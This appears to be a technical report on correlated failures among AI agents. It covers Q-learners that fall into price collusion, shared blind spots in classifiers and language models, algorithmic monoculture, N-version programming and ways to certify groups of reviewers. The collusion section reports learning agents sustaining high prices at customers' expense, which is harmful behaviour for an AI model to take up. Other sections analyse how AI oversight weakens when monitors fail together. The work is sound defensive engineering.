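A change in a report's layout could alter the behaviour of every agent that reads it. Engineers should retest the whole group after such a change, because small shifts in individual responses may fade or build up as the agents react to each other.

### Learners that fall into step

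Agents can also move together without a signal or an incentive to match. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this happens to two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each has 2 dollars and can put them into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor g and split equally. With g = 1.8, both earn 3.60 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, it earns 1.80 and the other earns 3.80. A learner earns 0.20 more by keeping its money, whatever the other does, yet the learners contribute most of the time.

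They do so because their estimates are wrong in the same way at the same time. While both contribute, each learns that contributing is worth about 3.60. Occasional experiments show that keeping the money earns 3.80, so one agent switches and the other soon follows. Now both earn 2, and their estimates for keeping the money fall quickly. They rarely try contributing, so their estimates for it stay close to 3.60, which was correct only while the partner contributed too. Both agents' estimates for keeping the money drop below that value at nearly the same time, and they return to contributing together.

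Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It depends on agents exploring rarely and updating only their estimate for the action they just took. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the cycle and learn not to choose an action that is always worse. These agents must know or be able to work out what the action they didn't take would have earned.

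In this game, coupling raises both agents' payoffs. Between competing sellers, the same process keeps prices high at their customers' expense. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that this process also requires the sellers to update their prices at the same time. They let two Q-learners, each choosing between a high and a low price, learn through 100,000 simultaneous updates, then had them update at separate random times. Cooperation on the high price broke down because an agent that raised its price now faced a rival still charging the low one, so the higher price appeared unprofitable.

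This protection weakens if sellers can see each other's prices. Q-learners that based their decisions on the rival's current price still colluded even when they never updated together, and they learned to punish price cuts. When they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, collusion largely disappeared unless most updates coincided. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms give pricing software average prices over time instead of current prices.

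Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, tested sellers that use neural networks and can set any price within a range. They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

| Timing of price updates | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.69 |
| At separate random times | 0.36 |
| At separate random times, with a delay in seeing the rival's price | 0.28 |

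A longer delay did not reduce the index further, leaving it at 0.30. In this comparison, the sellers with separate timing also updated half as often. In another test, they updated at the same average rate as the simultaneous sellers and the index was still only 0.40, so timing itself seems to matter. Each result comes from three to five training runs.

When sellers updated separately but saw the rival's current price, collusion remained strong in the first pricing study and fell by about half in the second. The studies used different learning methods, and Murthy and Pandey acknowledge that their agents might learn to collude with more training.

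They also report that a temporary drop in demand lowered prices, which did not recover within the trial. They take this as a sign that the shock disrupted the sellers' coordination. But the average price was slightly higher than in the same condition without a shock, so the evidence for lasting damage is weak.

Different kinds of learner may also fail to coordinate. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a DeepSeek language model tried to establish high prices with an already trained Q-learner. The Q-learner did not respond, even when it was allowed to keep learning, and the two never sustained collusion. This mismatch benefits customers, but it would harm a team that needs to coordinate.

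## Measuring how far agents fail together

When a shared signal is wrong, all the agents that follow it fail together. Agents that share a network, reward or training history can also fail together without receiving any signal. Extra agents protect a system only if they fail on different occasions, so an engineer who adds a second reviewer or a backup needs to know how often both will fail at once.

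### The common-cause model

Suppose every agent fails at rate p. With probability c, something common to all of them decides the outcome, and they all fail together with probability p or all succeed. Otherwise, each agent fails independently with probability p. The chance that n agents all fail is then

c × p + (1 − c) × p^n

For two agents, the probability that both fail exceeds the independent rate p² by c × p × (1 − p). Dividing that excess by p × (1 − p), the variance of one agent's outcome, gives c, so c is the correlation between any two agents' failures.

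Take reviewers who each miss 10% of faults:

| Number of reviewers | All miss the fault if independent | All miss the fault if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 3.0% |

When c is 0.3, the second reviewer still catches most of what the first misses, but the third adds little. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the rate below c × p, which is 3% here.

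Even a small common cause can produce most of the undetected errors. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) has a formula of this type for computers that run a calculation twice and compare the results. The comparison misses an error only if both runs go wrong in the same way. Suppose, using this report's own figures, that each run goes wrong 1% of the time, in one of 1,000 equally likely ways. Independent runs would produce matching errors about once in ten million calculations. If the two runs share a single outcome 10% of the time, the formula gives matching errors in about one in a thousand calculations.

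### How many agents a group is worth

The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable. It follows from the earlier formula for the error in several evaluators' average score:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7. A thousand would count as 3.3, because the effective number can't exceed 1/c.

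This number applies to averages, and using it to estimate the chance that everyone fails gives too low a figure. The ten reviewers in the table all miss a fault 3% of the time, while two independent reviewers would both miss it only 1% of the time. The ten together are therefore about as good at catching faults as one and a half independent reviewers (this report's calculation).

The correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often larger groups fail together. Suppose there is no common cause, but 27% of faults are hard to spot, and each reviewer independently misses 37% of the hard faults and none of the easy ones. A single reviewer then misses 10% of all faults and a pair misses 3.7%, as in the table. But three reviewers all miss 1.4%, compared with 3.1% under a common cause, and ten all miss about one in 77,000, compared with 3% (calculated here). Adding reviewers is worthwhile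 here but nearly useless under a common cause. Tests on pairs can't distinguish the two cases, so an engineer who plans to use ten reviewers has to test more than two at a time.

### Tasks that need every agent and tasks that need only one

Correlated failure isn't always harmful. Suppose ten agents each fail 1% of the time:

| How the agents fail | Success rate if the task needs all ten | Failure rate if the task needs only one |
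|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90.4% | Practically zero |
| With c = 0.3 | 93.0% | 0.3% |
| Always together | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, but correlation concentrates them in fewer trials. This helps when a single failure ruins a trial, because more trials have no failures. The team of 100 described at the start, in which everyone had to comply, would succeed 99% of the time instead of 37% if its members always failed together. Correlation is harmful when agents are meant to cover for each other, because the backups fail when they are needed.

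Many systems contain both kinds of task. If ten agents each write one part of a program and another agent checks the result, correlation among the writers helps, because one bad part is enough to break the program, but correlation between the writers and the checker does harm. An engineer with two models might therefore use one for all the writing and the other for the checking, if the two fail on different occasions.

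### One set of errors, six measures

Researchers measure joint failure in several ways, and the figures aren't interchangeable. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. Each gets 200 wrong, including 120 that both get wrong, and on 72 of those 120 they choose the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint errors divided by the number expected from independent models | 3.0 | How far independence underestimates joint errors |
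| Correlation of errors, written φ | 0.50 | Whether the models err on the same questions |
| Joint errors as a share of questions that either model got wrong | 43% | How much the two sets of errors overlap |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% | Whether joint errors look like agreement |
| Same wrong answer, when either is wrong | 26% | Overlap and agreement combined |
| Agreement beyond chance, on right and wrong answers | 0.40 | How alike the models are overall |

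The first three figures don't depend on which wrong answer each model gave. If the models had picked their wrong answers at random, they would have given the same one in about 40 of the 120 joint errors, and only the last three figures would be lower. This matters in a vote because two models that give the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement at least shows that one of them is wrong.

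Some of these measures also depend heavily on how often the agents fail. In the common-cause model with c at 0.3, the first measure is 3.7 when agents fail 10% of the time and 31 when they fail 1% of the time. The third measure can be large even when agents are independent. If two independent agents each fail 90% of the time, they have 82% of their failures in common. Even φ has a ceiling when failure rates differ. If one agent fails 10% of the time and the other 30%, φ can't exceed 0.51. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that φ and the overlap measure could reverse the order of two test conditions for this reason. They prefer the odds ratio, which is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. It equals 1 for independent agents at any failure rate.

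### Two classifiers with the same data

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured joint errors in a system that sorts network traffic by how serious a threat it poses. Two of its three parts make predictions. One is a random forest, in which hundreds of decision trees vote, and the other looks up the five most similar past cases. Neither is a language model. The third part compares their answers and decides which cases a person should check.

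On 82,332 test records, the two classifiers were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many, and the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.61. At these error rates, the ratio couldn't have exceeded about 5. The two methods work very differently, but they learned from the same records and used the same 30 features, so both could miss an attack that looked harmless in those features.

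The classifiers agreed with each other in 57.2% of the cases that the system got wrong, and a warning based on disagreement would have missed all of these. For the most dangerous mistakes, in which the system rated a threat too low, McDonnell and colleagues report that the classifiers agreed in 90.6% of cases. That figure is high partly because the system chose the more severe rating when the classifiers disagreed, which prevented most of the dangerous mistakes in those cases but had no effect when they agreed. Without this rule, the figure would have been about 41% (this report's calculation from the published error rates).

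McDonnell and colleagues also argue that better classifiers make the problem worse. They base this on comparing a lighter random forest with a heavier one. The heavier one was half a percentage point more accurate, and φ rose from 0.58 to 0.61. On a second dataset, from hospitals, φ rose only from 0.279 to 0.283. These small increases are weak support for a general rule, though studies of language models suggest the same.

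### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

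Random picking underestimates how often independent guessers would agree, because some wrong answers tempt almost anyone. If 60% of those who err choose one wrong option and 20% choose each of two others, two independent guessers who both err would agree 44% of the time (this report's calculation). Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. In a group that votes, the shared wrong answer wins whatever the cause.

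Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On four-option questions, it is 81.3% for two models that are each right 90% of the time and 33.3% for two that are each right half the time. If the models in each pair agree on 90% of questions, the measure is 0.46 for the accurate pair and 0.85 for the weaker one (calculated here). The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models count as similar if both are nearly tied between the same two options but narrowly favor different ones.

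Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models were more alike. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. All these models are at least a year and a half old.

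Joint failures can become rarer even as the correlation between models' errors rises. Suppose each model in an older pair is wrong 40% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, and each model in a newer pair is wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. Joint errors fall from 21% to 5.5% of questions. But when the first model in the newer pair is wrong, the second is right only 45% of the time, about the same as in the older pair and far below the 90% expected if their errors were independent (this report's calculation).

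### Why counting vendors is a poor guide

Buying models from several companies may not make their failures much more independent. On the second leaderboard studied by Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often. Company mattered more on the first leaderboard, where sharing a company added almost 7 points and sharing an architecture added about 8.

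Models with different names can also be closely related. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer both got about 22% of all questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer who compared the two models' answers to catch mistakes would have missed almost all of these shared errors.

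The best evidence comes from an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues that deliberately varied the models. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did, with an odds ratio of about 780. Some of these joint failures may be mistakes that the first agent passed on, so the comparison between conditions is more informative than the 90% figure. Using a different model for one of the agents significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing the two models from different vendors did not weaken it significantly further, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that it would.

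Changing only the prompt may do even less. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, gave three copies of one small model different roles, such as careful solver and sceptical checker, and tested them on 100 school mathematics problems. A second program turned each agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between agents' vectors was 0.89, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Patel calculated that the three vectors spanned the equivalent of 2.17 independent directions and concluded that the committee was worth roughly two agents.

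That conclusion doesn't follow, because the study measured how alike the texts were, not whether the agents failed together. Three correct solutions to the same problem will resemble each other. Entering 0.89 as the correlation in the formula for the effective number would give 1.1 agents instead of two, but neither figure measures how often the three make the same mistake. The measured similarity also depended on the program used. Accuracy was 83% when Patel forced the three lists of numbers to be completely dissimilar before weighting the votes and 87% when he left them alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

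The direct approach is to run the candidate models on the same sample of the intended task and count how often they fail together. This takes many tests when joint failures are rare. If two models fail together on 1% of tasks, there is about a 5% chance that 300 tests will show no joint failures, and 1,000 tests would typically show 4 to 17 (calculated here).

### Predicting joint failure from ordinary text

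A way of spotting independent models without thousands of scored tests would be useful, and Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose one based on file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, the program can compress them better together than separately. With C for compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

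(C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If the texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 200 bytes together, the distance is 0.83. If they compress to 130 bytes together instead, it is 0.25.

The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and calculated the distance between every pair of models. Two models can seem close just because they use the same characters equally often, so the researchers shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances didn't account for. They interpret the remainder as a sign of how much the processes that generate the texts differ, though it doesn't show what happens inside the models.

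They then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. From this they subtracted the agreement expected from the models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. This correction addresses the problem of tempting options in the earlier studies.

Pairs of models whose ordinary writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten sets of questions. The corrected measure of shared wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Similarity of meaning predicted almost nothing by itself. The same measure was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most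 distant, so two models can evidently say different things and still make the same mistakes.

A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, so distance can help an engineer shortlist models but can't replace testing them on the task. The correlation also depends on the shuffling step. Without it, greater distance was slightly associated with *more* shared errors. Tieman and Markou studied pairs of existing models and didn't test whether a team assembled from distant models performs better.

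### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

Correlation can also do harm when nothing has gone wrong. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement.

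Here is a small example, constructed for this report. Two firms each hire one of three candidates. One candidate is outstanding and worth 1 to a firm, and the others are worth 0. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Each firm has its own evaluator, who puts the outstanding candidate first half the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. Both firms could instead use an algorithm that puts her first 70% of the time and otherwise ranks at random. A firm's average gain is:

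| | The other firm uses its evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 0.458 | 0.408 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.542 | 0.450 |

The algorithm is the better choice for a firm whatever the other one does. But if both use it, each gains 0.450, less than the 0.458 each would gain if both kept their evaluators. The outstanding candidate then finds a job 90% of the time instead of 91.7%, because both firms pass her over if the algorithm ranks her last, whereas two separate evaluators would have to pass her over independently. The firms' total gain would be highest if one used the algorithm and the other its evaluator, and she would then find a job 95% of the time. Sharing the algorithm would beat using two evaluators if it reliably put her first more than 75% of the time and ranked the candidates randomly otherwise.

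Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies to many ways of ranking candidates, provided that a firm choosing second would prefer an independent ranking to sharing its rival's equally accurate one, and would gain if its rival's ranking were less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them jointly worse off.

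The losses in the examples are small. In one case with two firms, total quality was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gained 0.551 instead of 0.552. The theorem's conditions also don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking. The theorem therefore proves that a more accurate shared algorithm can do harm, but not that it usually does.

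Kim and colleagues compared the theory with simulated hiring, using 20 language models to rate real résumés. As the theory predicts, firms hired fewer of the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model than when they used different ones. But firms did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models had more errors in common than a random selection did, but in this comparison their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

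### Shared parts

Firms that use different algorithms may still build them from the same parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing parts makes every system fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' failures were independent.

On three datasets about people, systems reliably failed the same individuals more often when they were trained on the same data. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. These systems failed the same people more consistently when developers kept the foundation model fixed and trained only a small final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. Sharing a foundation model is a reason to test for joint failure, but it doesn't determine the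 result.

Their ratio, like the first measure in the earlier table, grows as failures become rarer. It also grows with the number of systems. With a failure rate of 10% and c at 0.3, the ratio is 3.7 for two systems and 31 for three (this report's calculation). Comparing the ratio between industries with different numbers of firms would therefore be misleading.

### What the critics of the monoculture argument say

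The best-known objection to monoculture is that one algorithm will shut some people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this objection is mostly mistaken. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem.

Their main point is that the number of jobs is fixed. If one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm using the same ranking hires the runner-up. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people remain without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Different algorithms can also exclude someone they all rate highly. A candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite.

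In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random, though some of those rejected may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm, so half would go without a job under any system. Those who found one tended to get a firm they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because a favoured applicant received several offers and could choose.

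Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm might create a crowding problem, with firms pursuing the same candidates and leaving vacancies unfilled. They also consider whether monoculture encourages applicants to game the system. Applicants gain more from gaming an algorithm that every firm uses, but when firms use different algorithms, an applicant can still pick one firm and game its algorithm. As a possible advantage of monoculture, they note that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single ranking determines who is hired.

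Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together contain more information than any one of them, so they can produce better decisions than a single shared algorithm that is as accurate as each of them. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the algorithms into one that every firm uses, though they say it is unclear whether firms could do this in practice. Losing the second opinion is what harmed the firms in the two-firm example, and a shared system can keep that opinion. For instance, a shared list could start with the first evaluator's favourite and continue with the second evaluator's favourite among the rest. The outstanding candidate would then find a job 91.7% of the time, just as with separate evaluators (this report's calculation).

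Their defence is strongest where people compete for a fixed number of places, because rejecting one candidate leaves a place for another. But when reviewers look for faults, nobody benefits if they all miss a dangerous one, and the total harm depends on how often their misses coincide. Combining their judgements into one program would keep their different knowledge, but a bug in that program would suppress them all at once.

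## Building checks that do not fail together

Engineers met this problem in ordinary software long before anyone built AI reviewers. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate programmers write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and a vote picks the majority answer. The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The very high reliability it is meant to provide depends on the versions failing independently.

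### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and checked every result against a heavily tested reference program.

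Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times (calculated here from the published failure rates). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. One program failed 323 times, and each time a program from the other university failed on the same input, although fewer than one such coincidence would be expected if failures were independent.

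*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults that made programs fail together. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The specification didn't cause this error. Other programs failed together because different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, happened to affect the same inputs.

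Voting still helped. A vote among three of the programs would have failed on 37 of the million inputs on average, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input, by this report's calculation from the published counts.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students objected that the programs were written in a casual classroom process and tested too little. They pointed to their own study of six versions, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that what matters is whether programs fail at the same time, not whether their faults are identical, and that the UCLA study had not tested this. They added that the UCLA study's 64-page specification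 prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

That account gives only one side of the quarrel, but a later experiment supports it. A NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. According to the team's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the benefit of extra versions depends on how far design faults lead to independent failures. Both experiments used small programs written by students, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence overstate the method's benefit, not that the method is useless.

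### Mapping what the agents share

Even hardware backups can share a weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. Hardware designers therefore search for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them.

For AI agents, the search can start with a list of what each one depends on. Suppose five agents vote on whether to delete database copies that seem to be unused. In this invented example, an asterisk marks every item that several agents depend on:

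| Agent | Reward source | Base model | Training data | Retrieval index | Tool for checking use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rating program* | Model A* | Old tickets* | Staff handbook* | Monitoring service* |
| 2 | Rating program* | Model A* | Old tickets* | Staff handbook* | Monitoring service* |
| 3 | Rating program* | Model B* | Old tickets* | Staff handbook* | Monitoring service* |
| 4 | Rating program* | Model B* | Old tickets* | Staff handbook* | Network log* |
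| 5 | Rating program* | Model C | Security reports | None | Network log* |

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) shows how to measure the weakness of such a vote. The engineer lists which agents a fault in each item could reach, then finds the smallest number of faults that together reach enough agents to approve an action. If a deletion needs three votes, that number is one, because a fault in the monitoring service could reach agents 1, 2 and 3.

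All five agents may agree that a copy is unused, but they rely on only two sources. Suppose each source wrongly shows a busy copy as unused 2% of the time, independently of the other, and the agents always believe their source. If deletion requires three votes, the group approves deleting a busy copy 2% of the time, as often as a single agent would. Five separate sources would reduce this to 0.008%. With the existing two sources, requiring four or five votes reduces it to 0.04%, because both sources then have to be wrong (this report's calculations).

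Adding agents doesn't help if the number of votes required stays the same. The extra agents never increase the number of faults needed to cause a wrong approval, as He and Yu prove, and they can raise the risk of one. For example, if two more agents read the network log, a fault in the log could also be enough by itself to get a deletion approved, and the error rate would rise from 2% to about 4%.

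Requiring four votes protects against a fault in either usage source, but not against the faults in the other columns. A wrong instruction in the handbook reaches four agents, and a rating program that favours deletions reaches all five. The map may also be incomplete. For example, the monitoring service and the network log might both copy their figures from one database, which would make them a single source. He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared.

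Even a complete map shows only which agents a fault can reach, not whether it will mislead them. He and Yu simulated three reviewers, two of whom had to approve. When all three used the same corrupted evidence, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when running on one model and 96.8% when running on three. With separate evidence and one model, they approved 6.7%. These results don't show that separate evidence protects better than separate models, because the simulated reviewers followed programmed error rates and this comparison left out faults in a shared model. He and Yu also designed 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

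### Limits that need no independence

Suppose three checks each miss 5% of faults. If they are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.0125% of the time. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The maximum is 5% because any fault that all three miss must be among the 5% that each check misses. Testing two of the checks on the same faults can narrow the range. If both miss the same 1% of faults, all three can't jointly miss more than 1%.

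Engineers can also test all the checks together on cases with known faults. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n fault cases is

(1 − q)^n

If the joint miss rate q is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n fault cases falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. About 3,000 cases without a joint miss are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n cases without a joint miss. If one joint miss occurs, the number of cases needed rises to about 4,700. Showing that the rate is no higher than the 0.0125% that independence predicts would take about 24,000 cases without a joint miss.

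Such cases accumulate slowly in ordinary tasks. If one proposed deletion in a hundred is unsafe, collecting 3,000 fault cases takes about 300,000 proposals. Engineers can plant faults instead, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that test writers may overlook the same things as programmers.

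Testing can't establish extreme reliability. American regulators in practice expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also can't justify assuming that failures are independent at this level of reliability.

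### Certifying a group from its test results

Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found that two copies of one model usually fail together, also developed a way to certify a group of agents without assuming that they fail independently. They run the agents on the same tasks and record how often each agent succeeds, how often both agents in each pair succeed, and how often all three in each group of three succeed. A program then finds the lowest success rate for the whole group that is consistent with these figures, allowing for sampling error.

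They applied this method to four agents on 717 tasks. Using the results for single agents and pairs, it guaranteed that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, and that result alone supports a guarantee of about 50% (calculated here). The method is therefore most useful when engineers have tested smaller groups but not the whole system.

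A common alternative, fitting a standard statistical model of correlated failures, can be dangerously wrong. In one set of simulations, the model matched how single agents and pairs behaved but not how three agents behaved together. Its lower limit on the success rate should have been correct in 95% of simulations, but it was correct in 36% with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. The limit was correct less often with more tasks because the extra data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The limit from the search was correct in every simulation.

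Another of their methods lets a team check the results after every task and stop whenever they look good enough. It works like a series of bets. In one version, which certifies a success rate above 80%, an imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.125, and each failure halves it. If the true rate is 80% or lower, the gambler gains nothing on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The team can certify the rate once the gambler reaches $20, which takes 26 successes if there are no failures.

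The search assumes that test tasks are independent draws from the same mix the agents will face in use. A certificate covers only the tested mix, model versions and arrangement of agents, so updating a shared model makes the certificate out of date. The betting method doesn't need independent tasks, but its certificate records past performance. In one test, the certificate remained in force through 340 consecutive failures, by design, so a team needs a separate alarm for declining performance.

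### Several models from one dataset

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They study yes-or-no decisions with a fixed correct answer. For example, several banks might each use their own model to judge whether an applicant qualifies for a loan.

Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake because the data is misleading or because of random choices during training. New random choices help only with mistakes of the latter kind. The paper's guarantee covers learning methods whose prediction for a given case, with the random choices fixed, stays the same on two different samples of data with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. Suppose one training run gets a case wrong with probability q, which must be below one half. The probability that k runs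 on the same data all get it wrong is then at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

for all but a share √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three runs, the limit is 0.8%, but it may not hold for one dataset in ten. Three separate datasets would give 0.0125% (both figures were calculated here). Learning methods this consistent also need far more data, at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend collecting k times as much data and training each model on its own part, unless the engineer needs consistency for another reason.

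No training method can make up for missing information. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with unusual records. A dataset of 1,000 qualified applicants has no member of this group 37% of the time, and one of 7,000 has none 0.1% of the time (this report's calculation). If the group is missing, every model may reject its members, no matter how many models there are. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing this risk requires more data.

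If the total amount of data is fixed, splitting it between models makes each one less accurate but can still reduce joint errors. For two models, the guaranteed upper limit on joint errors is lower than the standard limit for one model trained on all the data and used twice. The proof requires that a single available decision rule is right in every case, a condition that real data rarely meets.

Training models on separate data helps less when they share a pretrained model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that models built on half of all pretrained models have a 9% chance of error on a certain case, and models built on the other half have a 1% chance. If their errors are otherwise independent, three models built on separate pretrained models will all err on that case 0.0125% of the time, compared with 0.0365% for three that share one. Reviewers built on one language model may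 therefore keep its blind spots even if each learns from different examples.

### Four changes to one system

The options can be compared on a simpler version of the database system, with two agents that must both approve a deletion. Both use Model A and the monitoring service. Suppose that, for a copy still in use, the service wrongly reports no activity 2% of the time, the model overlooks the danger 3% of the time, and either error makes both agents approve. A different model or data source has the same error rate but errs independently. The last column is this report's own calculation:

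| Change | Common cause removed | Common causes left | Main cost | Unsafe deletions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All | None | 4.9% |
| Model B for one agent | Blind spots of Model A | Monitoring service, rating program | Running and testing another model | 2.1% |
| Network log for one agent | Errors in the monitoring service | Model A, rating program | Maintaining another data source | 3.0% |
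| Fixed rule that checks the network log | Model, monitoring service and rating program, where the rule applies | Cases the rule doesn't cover | Blocking some safe deletions | 0.3% |
| Disconnecting the copy for a week before deleting it | None | All, but most errors become reversible | A week of storage and some interruptions | 4.9%, before the week's delay |

Changing both the model and the data source for one agent would reduce the rate to 0.2%. In practice, the gain from a second model would probably be smaller, because different language models share many errors. A wrong reward from the rating program could still mislead both agents, whatever models and data they use.

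The fixed rule blocks a deletion if the network log shows any connection in the past week. The calculation assumes that the log is wrong 2% of the time and that 5% of copies in use have no connection in a given week. Most of the benefit comes from using separate data. If the rule checked the monitoring service instead of the log, the agents and the rule would together approve 2.1% of unsafe deletions. The calculation also assumes that copies the rule overlooks are no harder for the model to judge than other copies. The rule and the model might both misjudge a copy that people use once a month, just as separately written programs failed together on difficult inputs.

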